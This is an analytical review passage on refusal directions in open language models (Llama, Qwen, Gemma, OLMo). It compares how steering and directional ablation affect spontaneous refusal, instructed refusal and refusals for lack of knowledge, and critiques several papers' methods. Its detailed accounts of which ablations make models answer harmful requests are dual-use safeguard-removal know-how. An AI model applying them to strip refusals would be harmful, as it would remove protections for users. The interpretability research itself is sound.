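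Llama 3.1 70B fits the persistence reading well, and Llama 3.1 8B mostly does too, but neither result counts against the harm reading. Zhao and colleagues found that adding a harmfulness direction caused refusals far more reliably in Llama 3 than in Qwen2. If representing a request as harmful readily leads to refusal in Llama models but not in Qwen models, a direction for harm alone should steer Llama models well and Qwen models badly, which is roughly the pattern in the table.

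The persistence reading can explain that pattern only with the added assumption that spontaneous refusal survives the order in Llama and disappears in Qwen. This is possible, but the harm reading explains the split by a previously measured difference. The match is still loose, because the measurements come from older models and the harmfulness direction came from the last instruction token.

Results from Llama 3.1 8B also hint that the ordered data yield a direction for harm. Affine ablation worked better than linear ablation with directions from ordinary data (84% against 63%), but worse with directions from the ordered data (43% against 84%). A direction for harm would explain the second result, because linear ablation acts at every layer and can remove harm before refusal forms, whereas affine ablation acts at one layer, which may be too late. But the two methods also took their directions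 from different tokens and layers, so I consider this weak evidence.

The results for Qwen 2.5 72B are hard to reconcile with persistence. Ablation failed, and it depends only on the vector's direction, so the order must have changed that direction. A shorter vector could explain only why addition failed, since both methods add the difference in means at its original length.

This result is compatible with the harm reading. Qwen's direction comes from layer 58 of 80, and the model may already have converted its representation of harm into one of refusal by then. The direction from ordinary data still works at that layer, which would be expected if it contained a refusal component that the order cancels out.

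A more mundane explanation is that the order dictates an exact sentence, which a model can copy without using the request. If Qwen 2.5 72B attends mainly to the order, the activations at the template tokens may contain little about harm or spontaneous refusal, and the difference in means would mostly reflect topic and phrasing. An order to answer every request with a neutral sentence, such as a remark about the weather, would help to test this. If the direction degraded in the same way, the cause would be the fixed reply rather than the refusal.

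Results from the remaining models are inconclusive. Qwen 2.5 7B loses roughly a third to a half of the usual effect. Gemma 2 9B keeps most of it under linear steering but loses most of it under affine steering, where the chosen position also moved from layer 24 to layer 16. The harm reading easily fits these intermediate results, but it would also have fit many other outcomes, which is partly a weakness.

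Both readings also assume that the models obeyed the order on every request. Siu and colleagues show obedient replies to one harmless and one harmful request but don't report how often the models obeyed overall. If a model sometimes answered harmless requests despite the order, refusal would still differ between the harmful and harmless sets, and the direction would partly reflect that difference.

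### Whether such directions induce refusal

Zhao and colleagues cite this experiment to support their claim that the last template token mainly encodes shallow refusal signals. They say it shows that a direction computed from refused harmful and refused harmless requests may not induce refusal effectively. The argument makes sense because, if that token encodes mostly refusal and refusal is the same in both sets, subtracting one set's average from the other's should leave little that could make a model refuse.

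The results support this claim in only some models. Adding the direction from data with the order to refuse made Qwen 2.5 72B refuse 1% of harmless requests with either method, and Gemma 2 27B at most 10%. But Llama 3.1 8B refused 95% or 96%, and Gemma 2 9B refused 83% with linear steering. Llama 3.1 70B refused 30% to 38%, which is little evidence for the claim because adding the direction from ordinary data made it refuse only 30% to 46%.

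Most of these directions don't come from the last template token. When the data included the order to refuse, COSMIC selected that token in only two of twelve cases. The refusal rate was 95% for linear steering in Llama 3.1 8B and 1% for affine steering in Qwen 2.5 72B. These two cases bear most directly on the claim, and the Llama result contradicts it. Their refusal rates are within about a point of the highest and lowest for linear or affine addition.

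Where addition fails, adding a larger multiple of the vector might work, since cancelling refusal could leave the vector too short. In the toy model, 3h has length 3, compared with 5 for 3h + 4r. Siu and colleagues did not vary the strength in this experiment, but they did in another, on five models that rarely refused harmful requests. Adding a direction at strength 1 lowered compliance with harmful requests by 10 to 20 points. At strength 2 or 3 the effects were erratic, so a longer vector does not guarantee more refusals. In a Gemma 2 9B whose refusals they had first ablated, the stronger addition made the model more compliant than it was before the addition.

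### The mirror image: requests that the model answers

Another way to hold refusal constant is to compare harmful and harmless requests that a model answers. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this for *AdaSteer*, a method of defending models against jailbreaks, using three of the models in the table above: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They subtracted the average activation for answered harmful requests from the average for answered benign ones, at the last token of the input. Jailbreak prompts generally lay further towards the harmful end of the resulting direction than benign prompts, so the activations still reflect harmfulness when the model answers both kinds of request.

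They did not test how this direction alone affects refusal. Their method uses only the direction's component along a second direction, which they computed from refused and answered harmful requests. Steering with that component can't show how much influence harm has apart from refusal.

The two directions could still help to decide between the readings. In the toy model, answered harmful requests differ from answered harmless ones by 3h, once the sign is reversed, and refused harmful requests differ from answered harmful ones by 4r. The direction from requests under a constant order would have these cosines with them:

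| Reading | Cosine with the direction from answered requests (3h) | Cosine with the direction from harmful requests (4r) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm reading: 3h | 1 | 0 |
| Persistence reading: 3h + 4r | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Real values would be less tidy, and the comparison would have to use the same token and layer for all three directions. Neither Siu and colleagues nor *AdaSteer* reports this comparison, although it could be done with existing methods, the same three models and a few hundred prompts.

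## Orders to refuse everything: the direct comparison

Siu and colleagues used an order to refuse while choosing directions, but removed it before testing what those directions do. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues reported the effect of ablating a direction while the prompt still ordered the model to refuse. They tested directions from two different contrasts. This appears to be the most direct comparison of spontaneous and instructed refusal so far.

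Wang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B. In both models, a single direction computed from harmful and harmless requests controlled spontaneous refusal, but ablating it did little when the prompt ordered the model to refuse everything. They conclude that the two kinds of refusal have distinct structures in the activations, and that even five directions are too few to control the instructed kind. The evidence that the two kinds differ in some way is fairly good, but the evidence about the number of dimensions is much weaker, mainly because of where the directions for instructed refusal come from.

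### Request pairs and reply pairs

For spontaneous refusal, Wang and colleagues formed 200 pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless request, and took the difference between the two prompts' activations at the last token.

For instructed refusal, Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, wrote 200 benign questions. A model was then instructed to write five refusing and five complying replies to each question, and a judge model selected 200 pairs of replies that followed the instructions. Each question was joined to its reply, and the activation was taken at the last token of the reply.

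That text does not include the instruction that produced the reply. A reply pair therefore compares a question followed by a refusal with the same question followed by an answer, rather than a model given orders with a model given none. It is also unclear from the paper whether Gemma or the tested model wrote the replies. If Gemma did, the activations come from a model processing another model's refusals.

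### From one direction to five

Each set of pairs yields 200 difference vectors. Wang and colleagues used three methods to extract 1, 2, 3 or 5 directions from them. K-means sorts the vectors into groups and averages each group, so with one group it gives the ordinary difference in means. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions that account for most of the vectors' total squared length. Principal component analysis (PCA) does the same after subtracting the average difference from every vector.

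PCA subtracts the average difference before finding a direction, which can remove the refusal direction the researchers want. Suppose three pairs give the differences (4, 1), (4, −1) and (4, 0), where the first number measures refusal and the second measures topic. The average is (4, 0), so K-means and SVD both return the refusal axis. PCA subtracts that average, leaving (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0), so it returns the topic axis. Lee and colleagues also used PCA, but they applied it to the activations themselves instead of their differences, so the gap between refusing and complying examples stayed in the data.

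In Llama, K-means and SVD controlled spontaneous refusal effectively, and Wang and colleagues don't list PCA among the methods that worked. In Qwen all three methods worked, perhaps because harmful requests there vary in how strongly they trigger refusal. Wang and colleagues take these results as a sign that distinct directions can give comparable control, as Wollschläger and colleagues found. The evidence is weaker than Wollschläger and colleagues' because K-means and SVD may well return nearly the same direction, and Wang and colleagues report no cosines between them. They don't report the cosine between the request-pair and reply-pair directions either, so those two directions can be compared only by their effects.

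To ablate several directions at once, they remove everything in the activation that lies in the subspace the directions span. If the rows of a matrix V are the k directions, the operation is

x′ = x − Vᵀ(VVᵀ)⁺Vx

where ⁺ marks a generalised inverse, which corrects for directions that overlap. With one direction of length one, this is ordinary directional ablation. For addition, each direction has its own strength:

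x′ = x + a₁v₁ + … + aₖvₖ

The researchers tuned the layer and strengths for addition on separate validation prompts. They did not tune ablation, which by default covered the middle third of the model's layers. If a set of directions works better for addition than for ablation, the tuning may explain some of the difference.

Wang and colleagues define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that reliably controls a behaviour. Let S(k) be the success of an intervention with k directions. If the true number is t, they expect

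S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for k below t, and S(k) ≈ S(t) for k at or above t

for both addition and ablation. A behaviour is "1-dim steerable" if one direction works well in both tests and further ones add little. These conditions alone would also hold for a set of directions that never works, because a score of zero at every k has levelled off from the start. The definition therefore depends heavily on what counts as reliable control, and the paper sets no threshold.

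### The score and the four ablation tests

The steerability score is the share of replies that are coherent and show the intended behavior, which is refusing for addition and not refusing for ablation. If 30 of 100 replies still refuse after an ablation, 40 are gibberish and 30 are coherent answers, the score is 30%. A low score after ablation can mean that the model still refuses or that its replies are incoherent, so Wang and colleagues plot the share of incoherent replies separately.

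The addition test used 50 benign questions without an order to refuse. The ablation test used four conditions with 50 prompts each. One order tells the model to decline harmful queries politely but firmly. The other tells it to refuse all requests, whatever the topic, and state clearly that it cannot assist.

| Request | Order in the prompt | One direction from request pairs, both models | Up to five directions from reply pairs, Llama |
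|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | None | Suppresses refusal | Ineffective |
| Harmful | Refuse harmful requests | Suppresses refusal | Ineffective |
| Harmful | Refuse everything | Little suppression | Ineffective |
| Benign | Refuse everything | Little suppression | Ineffective |

When the model is ordered to refuse everything, the request-pair directions may fail less completely in Qwen than in Llama. Wang and colleagues write that these directions do not cover general refusal in Llama, but only that they do not "fully" cover it in Qwen.

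In Qwen, ablating the reply-pair directions did change refusals, but it also made many replies incoherent.

Results were more even when directions were added than when they were ablated. Adding one direction from the request pairs brought the score close to its maximum in both models, and adding more helped little. In Llama, with reply pairs and K-means, the score rose until about three directions and then levelled off. The reply-pair directions therefore have some influence on refusal in Llama, even though ablating them doesn't stop it. This would happen if the model could also refuse without using those directions.

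Each model gave three replies to each of 50 prompts, so every score is based on 150 replies. For a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points if the three replies to a prompt are independent, and about 14 if they always agree. This is precise enough to distinguish suppression from almost no suppression, but not to tell whether a score has levelled off between three and five directions.

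The judge's instructions could also distort some scores. They define a reply as invalid if it contains no relevant information, which could cover a plain refusal, although a later line restricts the label to repetition and gibberish. If the judge used the broader definition, it would have counted some successful refusals in the addition test as failures. The ablation scores would not have changed, because a refusal already counts as a failure in that test.

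Replies that neither refuse nor help could push the ablation scores the other way. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) sorted Gemma 2 9B's replies into formal refusals, deflections that change the subject or framing, and everything else. One ablation reduced formal refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 75% of replies, with 15% becoming deflections and 10% other replies. A judge who checks only for clear refusals could count those deflections as successes. The one-direction result for spontaneous refusal may therefore somewhat overstate the ablation's success, though deflections are unlikely to explain the whole gap between the conditions.

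### What the ablation cuts

The four conditions allow a sharper test than simply comparing harmful requests with orders to refuse. A model ordered to refuse harmful requests has to judge whether a request is harmful before it can obey, while a model ordered to refuse everything does not.

This suggests that the model can still refuse after the request-pair direction is ablated. The ablation may stop harm from triggering refusal, either by weakening the model's representation of harm or by stopping that representation from affecting the decision. The model then answers harmful requests, even when ordered to refuse them. It still follows an order to refuse everything because that order applies whether or not a request is harmful.

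Three simple accounts predict different results:

| What the direction carries | Harmful request, no order | Harmful request, order to refuse harmful requests | Any request, order to refuse everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole refusal decision, shared by both kinds of refusal | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| Only spontaneous refusal, while every order uses another route | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |
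| The link from harm to refusal | Answers | Answers | Refuses |
| Observed tendency | Answers | Answers | Refuses |

Only the account that includes a link from harm fits all the conditions without further assumptions. It also agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that models can represent harm separately from refusal.

The other accounts are still possible with small changes. The order to refuse harmful requests is a single sentence telling the model to do what it would do anyway, so it may add almost nothing to the spontaneous refusal. In that case, we can learn little about orders from the result. A shared refusal decision is also still possible if the request-pair direction captures only part of it and enough of the rest remains under the order to refuse everything, as in the toy example with a single refusal mechanism.

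*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that a direction from a mixture of eleven kinds of refusal suppressed refusal broadly, which is another reason not to rule out that the directions for harmful requests and for orders to refuse share a component.

If the link account is right, it is still unclear whether ablation impairs the model's recognition of harm or acts later, between recognition and refusal. Reblitz-Richardson's results on moral questions suggest damage to judgement itself in Llama 3.1 8B, but not in Qwen2.5 7B. One test would be to have the ablated model sort harmful requests from harmless ones, using the neutral answer words suggested earlier for the reply inversion task. If the model could still do this, it would still recognise harm, and the ablation would have to act later.

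### Why the reply-pair directions may fail

The request-pair directions come from just before the model replies, while the reply-pair directions come from the end of a finished reply, after the model has already refused or complied. Ablating the reply-pair directions may fail to affect the decision to refuse simply because the model represented that decision differently several dozen tokens earlier.

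*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) distinguishes the text that supplies the activations from the positions at which researchers read them. Changing either can change a steering vector, and Wang and colleagues changed both between their two sets. Small changes of position can matter a lot. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) compared two tokens of the chat template as sources of directions for moods, and steering succeeded about 73% of the time with one and 99% with the other. In experiments on steering a model's language, *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) found that averaging over all tokens worked better than using only the last one, which is sensitive to its position and to punctuation.

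The end of a reply may still contain useful information. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), which compares values that models express by themselves with values they express on instruction, built vectors from the first five, middle five and last five tokens of replies. It concluded that information about values is spread through the whole reply. Refusal may be similar, and the addition results in Llama suggest that some information about refusal remains at the end. But averaging over five tokens reduces the effects of punctuation and phrasing more than using a single token does.

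Lee and colleagues also contrasted refusing and agreeing replies, but they averaged the activations over the opening words, which are closer to the model's decision. Adding the resulting direction increased refusals of all kinds of prompt. In Hermes 2 Pro, a chat model built on Llama 3, subtracting it removed refusals in some categories of request. A direction derived from refusing and complying text can therefore reduce spontaneous refusal in at least one model, whereas the end-of-reply directions failed to do so in Llama. However, subtracting a vector is a different operation from ablating it, and Lee and colleagues did not test their vector against an order to refuse.

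The phrase "refusal in general contexts" is therefore too broad for what Wang and colleagues measured. In Llama, their reply-pair directions didn't suppress refusals of plain harmful requests, though a single request-pair direction did so easily. The reply-pair directions are probably poor at controlling refusal of any kind. A fairer counterpart to the request pairs would compare the same benign question with and without an order to refuse, at the last template token, before the model replies.

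### Wrong directions and too few directions

Wang and colleagues interpret the failure of ablating five directions as a sign that instructed refusal has a richer geometry. With a richer geometry, ablating each further direction would normally remove a little more of the refusal. In Llama, ablation was ineffective with either one direction or five.

Suppose that refusal under orders depends on a single direction r, and that all five ablated directions are perpendicular to it. The score would then stay near zero however many of the five the researchers ablated, because r would remain intact. So a flat, low score could mean either that the behaviour has many dimensions or that the researchers ablated the wrong directions. Llama's addition score, which rose until about three directions, is better evidence for several dimensions, but it concerns causing the model to refuse a benign question, not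 how it obeys an order.

In Qwen, the failure has a different cause. Ablating three or five directions damaged coherence, whether the directions came from request pairs or reply pairs. The damage is therefore not specific to instructed refusal, and we can't use the scores at three and five directions to infer how many dimensions either kind of refusal has.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the directions are entangled with more general abilities. They may be, but setting a component to zero can produce the same symptom if zero is far outside the model's normal range. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, showed this in a recurrent language model, which wrote random characters after ordinary ablation but coherent text after affine concept editing. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, link both weak effects and collapsed text to directions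 that overlap with what all of a model's activations have in common. They tested both models that Wang and colleagues used, but intervened only at the last layer.

### An order that stays in the prompt

The paper doesn't make clear where the order to refuse was placed in the test prompts. In its printed example, the order follows the question in the user's turn. But the wording there differs slightly from the order listed for the experiment, and the prompt for generating the data refers to a system instruction. In describing the tests, the researchers say only that they paired each query with an instruction.

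The placement of the order could change the result. An order after the question comes right before the template tokens, so it may have an unusually strong effect on the reply. An order in the system prompt comes earlier, but developers train many models to give priority to that text. If the order was in the user's turn, the experiment shows that a model can still follow a user's order to refuse after the ablation, but not whether the same is true of a developer's order.

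Each new token in the reply can attend to the order, wherever it appears in the prompt. The ablation removes one component from the activations but leaves the order's words in place. A harmful request also stays in the prompt, so this alone can't explain why only the order still produces refusals after ablation. The order has an advantage because it mentions refusal explicitly, whereas with a harmful request the model has to work out that the request is harmful and that harm calls for refusal.

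*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that a fixed intervention will keep working throughout a reply. Attention compares the current token with earlier ones, so a prompt's effect depends on the current token's state. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, adding one vector to existing tokens can reproduce the effect of extra prompt tokens at a given step. The same vector works at a later step only if the current token has changed in ways that don't affect the relevant comparisons. A longer prompt adds more conditions, and the order to refuse everything is about 40 words long. These proofs concern adding a vector, not ablating one, but they suggest that a single direction would rarely cancel an instruction over a whole reply. Similarly, when Goel and colleagues reversed the average shift that clinical guidance caused along a refusal direction in Llama,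 the guidance's effect did not reverse.

Wang and colleagues' narrower range of layers makes this problem worse. Arditi and colleagues ablated at every layer, but Wang and colleagues covered only the middle third, about 11 of Llama's 32 layers. The last third can still process the order and produce a refusal from it. *Refusal is redundantly distributed, not localized* reports that many layers of this Llama model carry refusal and no single layer is necessary, so the uncovered layers are a concern.

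Still, ablating the middle third of the layers was enough to end spontaneous refusals. The range of layers could explain the difference only if late layers restore an instructed refusal more easily than a spontaneous one, which is plausible but untested. Repeating the four conditions with ablation at every layer would show whether that also ends refusals under the order.

### One direction in other models

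Both test models are small, so the claim that spontaneous refusal needs only one direction may not hold for larger ones. Winninger (2026) tested this in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* on Qwen models of several sizes, using pairs of harmful and harmless requests matched in topic and sentence structure. Winninger used both the difference in means and RFM, which trains a classifier on the activations and finds the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered with harmful information.

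| Model | No ablation | Difference in means ablated | 1 RFM direction ablated | 3 RFM directions ablated | 5 RFM directions ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 65 | 77 | 75 | 96 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20 | 80 | 73 | 72 | 94 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2 | 51 | 52 | 83 | 92 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 7 | 20 | 62 | 73 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0 | 6 | 6 | 17 | 19 |

Ablating one direction had almost no effect in the two largest models. In Qwen3 8B, ablating three directions worked far better than ablating one. Llama did not show this gradual improvement with Wang and colleagues' reply-pair directions. Ablating up to ten random directions had no effect in either of the large models.

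Cheng et al. and Yamaguchi et al. both had much more success with a single direction in Qwen3 8B. Winninger selected layers by how well a classifier could separate harmful from harmless requests there. Refusal may be easiest to change at a different layer, so the 7% in the table may reflect a poor choice of layer as much as the structure of refusal.

Winninger's addition test also shows a problem with the idea of a single steering dimensionality. In Qwen3 8B, adding the strongest direction caused refusals of harmless requests. Adding the next direction caused some refusals but soon turned the output into nonsense, and the other three did little or nothing. Spontaneous refusal in this model therefore has at least three useful directions by the ablation test but only about one by the addition test. The definition of Wang and colleagues requires both interventions to improve together, so it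 doesn't give a clear number for this model.

### Repetitive refusals in training

If spontaneous refusal does have fewer dimensions than instructed refusal, the cause may be the wording that models learn rather than the reason for refusing. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, August 2026) examines where the single direction comes from in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model.

Safety training shows a model harmful requests together with refusals and adjusts it to make those refusals more likely. Consider only the first token of the refusal. Each token in the vocabulary has an output vector w, and the model favours a token when its last activation points along that token's vector. To make the first token r more likely, training pushes the last activation in the direction

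w(r) − w̄

where w̄ is the average output vector, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives to each token. If nearly all refusals begin with "I", as in "I'm sorry", nearly all requests push the activation in a similar direction. If refusals begin in many ways, the pushes spread out.

Labunets measured the spread with the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It equals 1 when all the rows lie along one line and grows as they spread over more directions. For the first tokens themselves, it is 1 divided by the share of the most common token, so it is 1 if every refusal begins with "I" and 4 if refusals are split equally among four first tokens.

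In one experiment, Labunets left the model unchanged and selected nine sets of 80 harmful prompts. Across the sets, the number of different first tokens in the dataset's refusals ranged from 1 to 16. In sets with more varied first tokens, the activations spread over more directions, and ablating a single direction tended to reduce refusals slightly less.

A second experiment controlled the wording through training. Labunets fine-tuned separate copies of the model to refuse 40 benign chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different refusal openings. To keep the comparison fair, Labunets trained each copy only until it refused about 60% of the questions. With more varied openings, the stable rank was again higher, and ablating one direction removed fewer of the refusals.

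These chemistry refusals are useful for the comparison with Wang and colleagues because the questions are harmless and the prompts contain no order to refuse. When the refusals all began alike, a single direction had a large effect on them, so refusal of harmless questions is not inherently complex. A model's spontaneous refusals may look one-dimensional because its developers trained it on a few stock openings, while the replies it writes under instructions draw on much more varied training.

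The evidence is limited. It comes from one model with a billion parameters, and the analysis covers only the first token of each refusal. Labunets also tested ablation on the same prompts used to compute each direction, so the results don't show how well a direction transfers to new requests. The experiments varied the wording of refusals in training, whereas Wang and colleagues varied the instructions in the prompt.

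If instructed refusal spreads over several directions because its wording varies, an order that dictates one exact sentence, like the one Siu and colleagues used, should produce refusals that need fewer directions than refusals in the model's own words. Varied wording would still not explain why the request-pair direction loses most of its effect under an order to refuse everything. The separation between harm and the order remains the better explanation for that loss.

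## Refusals for lack of knowledge, evidence or permission

Models also refuse when they lack knowledge, evidence or permission. For example, they decline to give the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, to describe what lies outside a photograph, or to reveal a system prompt. Wang and colleagues found that spontaneous and instructed refusals differ in the activations. If these other refusals also differ there from refusals of harmful requests, that finding may be one case of a general pattern in which the activations vary with the reason for refusing.

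### Eleven categories of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computes a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six categories concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech. Two concern things the model can't do, such as transcribing audio or having a childhood. Two contain requests that are incomplete or have no determinate answer, and one comes from XSTest. Each direction is a difference in means between 32 requests that a model should decline and 32 benign ones.

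In Gemma, the directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. Sampling noise can't explain the differences, because directions from separate samples of the same category had cosines of 0.97 or more.

A cosine of about 0.5 between two categories' directions doesn't show that they share a refusal component. Ten of the 11 directions were computed by subtracting the average of the same pool of benign requests. If that average and the averages for two categories were all equally far from one another, they would form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions would have a cosine of 0.5 whatever the categories had in common.

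The source of the requests also affects the cosines. A safety direction from the WildGuardMix collection had cosines of only 0.13 to 0.31 with the four directions for inability and unclear requests, which come from the CoCoNot collection. CoCoNot's own safety direction had cosines of 0.55 to 0.72 with the same four. It was slightly closer to the direction for indeterminate requests (0.72) than to the WildGuardMix safety direction (0.66). Since the benign requests came from WildGuardMix, every CoCoNot direction also includes the difference between the two collections. The researchers checked that each category covers many topics, but the collections may still differ in phrasing.

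Another comparison in Gemma is closer to instructed refusal because it involves refusals of benign requests. The direction between refused and answered benign requests had a cosine of about 0.10 with the direction between refused harmful requests and answered benign ones, and 0.39 with a version of that second direction from XSTest. These values should be higher if the two kinds of refusal shared a large component at that token. But it isn't clear from the paper whether Gemma itself refused those benign requests or whether the labels describe other models' replies.

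### The same refusals for different reasons

The researchers added each direction while the models responded to 100 harmful and 100 benign requests, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each. In Gemma, all 11 directions raised the refusal rate to at least 92% for both kinds of request. Most had a similar effect in the other models. The direction for incomplete requests was the exception. With it, Llama refused 65% of harmful and 70% of benign requests. It had no effect in Qwen, which refused 50% and 47%.

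All the directions can cause refusal, but some need a stronger push. A push strong enough to make a model refuse nearly everything hides this difference. At 60% of that strength in Gemma, the four directions for inability and unclear requests made the model refuse 47% to 71% of benign requests, while the other seven made it refuse 96% to 100%.

The directions differ more in the reasons the model gives for refusing. For each direction, a judge model sorted the replies to 25 harmful requests that the unmodified model had refused. The table shows the most common reason for refusal and its share.

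| Direction added | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the model as a person | Inability, 100% | Harm, 48% | Harm, 64% |
| Unsupported tasks | Inability, 100% | Unclear request, 40% | Inability, 84% |
| Indeterminate requests | Inability, 92% | Harm, 48% | Inability, 80% |
| Incomplete requests | Unclear request, 76% | Unclear request, 60% | Mostly no refusal |
| Safety, policy and XSTest (seven directions) | Harm, 56–100% | Harm, 68–92% | Harm, 96–100% |

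With the first of these directions added, Gemma was asked how to steal money from an old lady and replied that an AI is not capable of stealing. It would have refused anyway, but the added direction changed the reason it gave. The effect is much weaker in Llama.

The researchers separated reason from topic by rewriting the requests used to derive a direction, keeping their subject but inviting another kind of refusal. Steering Gemma with a direction from safety requests rewritten as requests beyond its abilities raised refusals citing inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites shifted the number of replies citing a given reason by only 4 to 7, and two had no such effect. The directions therefore carry some information about the reason for refusal, but how much depends on the reason.

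### What ablating a safety direction leaves

Two directions can have the same effect when added but different effects when ablated, as the toy example with a single refusal mechanism showed. When the researchers ablated a safety direction in Gemma, refusal rates fell to 0–15% in the safety and policy categories, but only to 34–45% in the other four. They interpret the remaining refusals as a sign that refusal has other components outside the safety direction.

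But Gemma had refused all of these requests beforehand, so the ablation also ended more than half of the refusals that had nothing to do with safety. After ablation, Llama and Qwen refused between 11% and 49% of the requests in those four categories. These figures are harder to interpret because the requests were chosen from Gemma's refusals, and the other two models might have answered some of them without the ablation.

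Another test pooled requests from all categories. The table shows the percentage of refused requests that were no longer refused after the researchers ablated a direction derived from 32 refused harmful requests and 32 answered benign requests in WildGuardMix.

| Model | Safety, policy and XSTest | Inability and unclear requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 95.7 | 25.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.5 | 53.3 |
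| Qwen 7B | 92.4 | 75.7 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 97.0 | 60.0 |

The Llama row apparently uses requests that a Qwen model refused, so it has the same problem as before. Even without that row, the overlap between kinds of refusal ranges from a quarter in Gemma to three quarters in Qwen 7B.

Some refusals may remain after a refusal mechanism is removed because the model lacks what it needs to comply. For example, it can't translate an attachment that is missing. The classifier also tends to count requests for clarification as refusals. When a user asked where to take a friend for dinner, the model asked what food the friend liked, and the classifier marked that reply as a refusal. The remaining refusals are therefore weak evidence for a second mechanism.

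A direction's failure to transfer is also weak evidence that another kind of refusal uses a different mechanism, because the direction may fail even on its own kind. In Gemma, ablating any of the 11 category directions ended at most 14% of refusals in the pooled test. Ablating the one from WildGuardMix ended only 2.5% of refusals in the safety group, although ablating the direction in the table above, which came from the same collection, ended 95.7%.

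The evidence for a common core also needs a correction. The paper's main table lists a direction from requests sampled in turn from all 11 categories as ending 87% of refusals in Qwen 7B, 70% in Llama and 81% in Gemma. According to the appendix, the Qwen figure is for the WildGuardMix direction, and the other two are for directions from the best of five samples of short questions that drew clear-cut refusals. Directions from requests sampled in turn ended only 35%, 38% and 46% of refusals on average. The short questions apparently also came from across the categories, so a mixture can work well in Llama and Gemma, but only with carefully chosen examples.

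The same appendix tests a direction derived partly from instructed refusals. A template in the user's turn forced the model either to comply or to reply "I cannot fulfill this request", with 32 harmful and 32 benign requests. Ablating the resulting direction ended 19% of refusals in Gemma and 45% in Qwen 1.8B, compared with 76% and 84% for the WildGuardMix direction. None of these refusals followed an order to refuse. The contrast also seems to vary the harmfulness of the request together with the dictated reply, so it can't isolate the effect of an order.

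The researchers also argue for a common core by using sparse autoencoders to break Gemma's activations down into 16,384 features. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features most associated with refused requests, and nearly 900 appeared on all 11 lists. This overlap may be inflated. Sparse autoencoders activate few features at any one token, so lists of 1,000 could include many features that barely distinguish refused requests from answered ones.

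### Knowledge and safety in matched requests

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, avoid mixing collections by writing requests in sets of four. One set asks how to find the phone number of:

- a character in a novel, which the model can't know
- a named neighbour, which would invade her privacy
- the Library of Congress
- the management office of the user's apartment building

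The last two requests are controls that a model should answer. Son and colleagues kept 213 sets for which all six of their models refused the first two requests and answered the others. The models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, each in its original form and in a version that the researchers trained further on both kinds of refusal.

The knowledge direction and the safety direction are each the average difference in activations between refused requests and their controls at the last template token. At the layer where the two directions aligned best, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79. In two newer models, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, it was 0.78 and 0.72. In Gemma 2 9B, it was 0.71, while the cosines between the WildGuardMix safety direction and the directions for inability and unclear requests were much lower, at 0.13 to 0.31.

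Some of that alignment may come from how the researchers edited the requests. In the example, both refused requests name an individual and both controls name an institution, so both directions include a difference between people and institutions. Son and colleagues checked for effects of shared wording by comparing the activations themselves, and found that the two refused requests were less alike than the two controls. This check wouldn't detect an edit made to both pairs.

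They also split each direction into a common part and a specific part, with reported lengths of 0.92 to 0.95 and 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths give no information beyond the cosine, because the common direction lies halfway between the other two. If the angle between those two is θ, the parts have lengths cos(θ/2) and sin(θ/2), so a cosine of 0.79 gives 0.95 and 0.32. Even two perpendicular directions would each have a common part of length 0.71.

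Linear probes, the simple classifiers that Frank used to detect political topics, provide better evidence. A probe that separated refused from answered requests beat a version with shuffled labels by about 0.45 in AUROC, while one that separated the two kinds of refusal beat its shuffled version by only 0.11. It is evidently much easier to read whether the model will refuse than why at the last template token.

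### Why the probes transfer unequally

Son and colleagues then trained a probe on one kind of refusal and tested it on the other. A probe trained on safety requests classified 80% to 86% of knowledge requests correctly, about as well as it classified safety requests. A probe trained on knowledge requests classified only 58% to 63% of safety requests correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They infer that safety refusals rely more on the component common to both kinds, while knowledge refusals rely more on a component of their own.

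A single shared component could produce the same asymmetry. Suppose that both kinds of refusal lie along one refusal axis, with all controls at 0, safety refusals at 2 and knowledge refusals at 6. Each probe puts its cut-off halfway between the two groups it was trained on.

| Probe trained on | Cut-off | Accuracy on knowledge requests | Accuracy on safety requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 3 | 100% | 50% |
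| Safety | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The knowledge probe fails on safety requests because both the refused requests and the controls fall below its cut-off. Under this explanation, knowledge refusals contain more of the common component than safety refusals do, the reverse of what Son and colleagues infer. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off and would be perfect in both directions, so reporting it for the transfer test would help decide between the explanations. The knowledge probe may also have learned to recognise invented names, which would be useless for safety requests.

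### Commit first, specify later

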